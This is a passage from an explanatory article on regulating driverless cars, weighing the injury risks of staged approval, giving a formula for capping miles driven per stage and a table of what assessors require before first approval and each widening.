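A fleet this large would drive nearly two million miles a week. Over that distance, a bad system would have about 23 injury crashes, compared with eight for human drivers, and a competent operator should notice quickly. When a system is probably good and its failures are easy to see, a long first stage can therefore lead to more injuries than it prevents. The stage is much more valuable when harm, such as delays to ambulances, is slow to appear in the data. In practice it may also have little downside, because a company with only 50 cars could not have driven 100 million miles anyway.

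The decision in a real case would depend on the current version's injury rate in the conditions at issue, how quickly the operator can detect and stop a failure, which districts would bear any harm, and what the new trips replace. A robotaxi ride that replaces a drunk driver's trip prevents more harm than one that replaces a bus journey.

On present evidence, the argument that delaying approval leads to more deaths is strong for a company with a record like Waymo's that wants to enter a city similar to those where it already operates. That record doesn't show how safe a newcomer's cars or a driverless truck would be. The objection is stronger in those cases, because nobody yet knows whether delay would increase or reduce deaths.

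Public consent also matters because a serious failure in an early stage could delay good systems as well as bad ones. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US campaign group, 81% of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with driverless cars, but 61% said that minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns.

### What an assessor should require

An assessor can limit the public's exposure by capping the distance driven in each stage:

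maximum miles = acceptable extra crashes / (worst plausible crash rate − human crash rate)

In the invented example, an assessor who will accept an expected two extra injury crashes can allow 2 / (12 − 4) = 0.25 million miles of driving. A bad system would have a 5% chance of driving that far without a crash, so a clean record would be real evidence that the system is not bad. A good system would have a 22% chance of at least one crash, so a single crash should lead to an investigation and more limited driving rather than automatic rejection.

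| | Before first approval | Before each widening |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software version, permitted conditions, assumptions and end date | Which old assumptions the new conditions could make false |
| Hazard search | A dated record, including a search by people outside the company | A new search for interactions between the new conditions and existing functions |
| Evidence | Supervised driving throughout the permitted conditions, with access to the underlying data | Results for the current version, and supervised driving in the new conditions |
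| Exposure | A cap on miles and on the number of cars in any one district | A new cap, based on the worst rate that the evidence still allows |
| Detection | Proof that the indicators register failures that the assessor has inserted | The same test with failures specific to the new conditions |
| Withdrawal | An unannounced drill in which the operator clears a street and stops the service | The same drill at the planned fleet size, with the phone network down |

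The assessor should treat a software release as a widening if it changes what can make the vehicle move, what can stop it, or which predictions the software uses to move or stop it. Other releases can go ahead if the company notifies the regulator and records why they are not widenings. The assessor should check a random sample of those records, because a company under pressure to release will be tempted to describe a large change as a small one.
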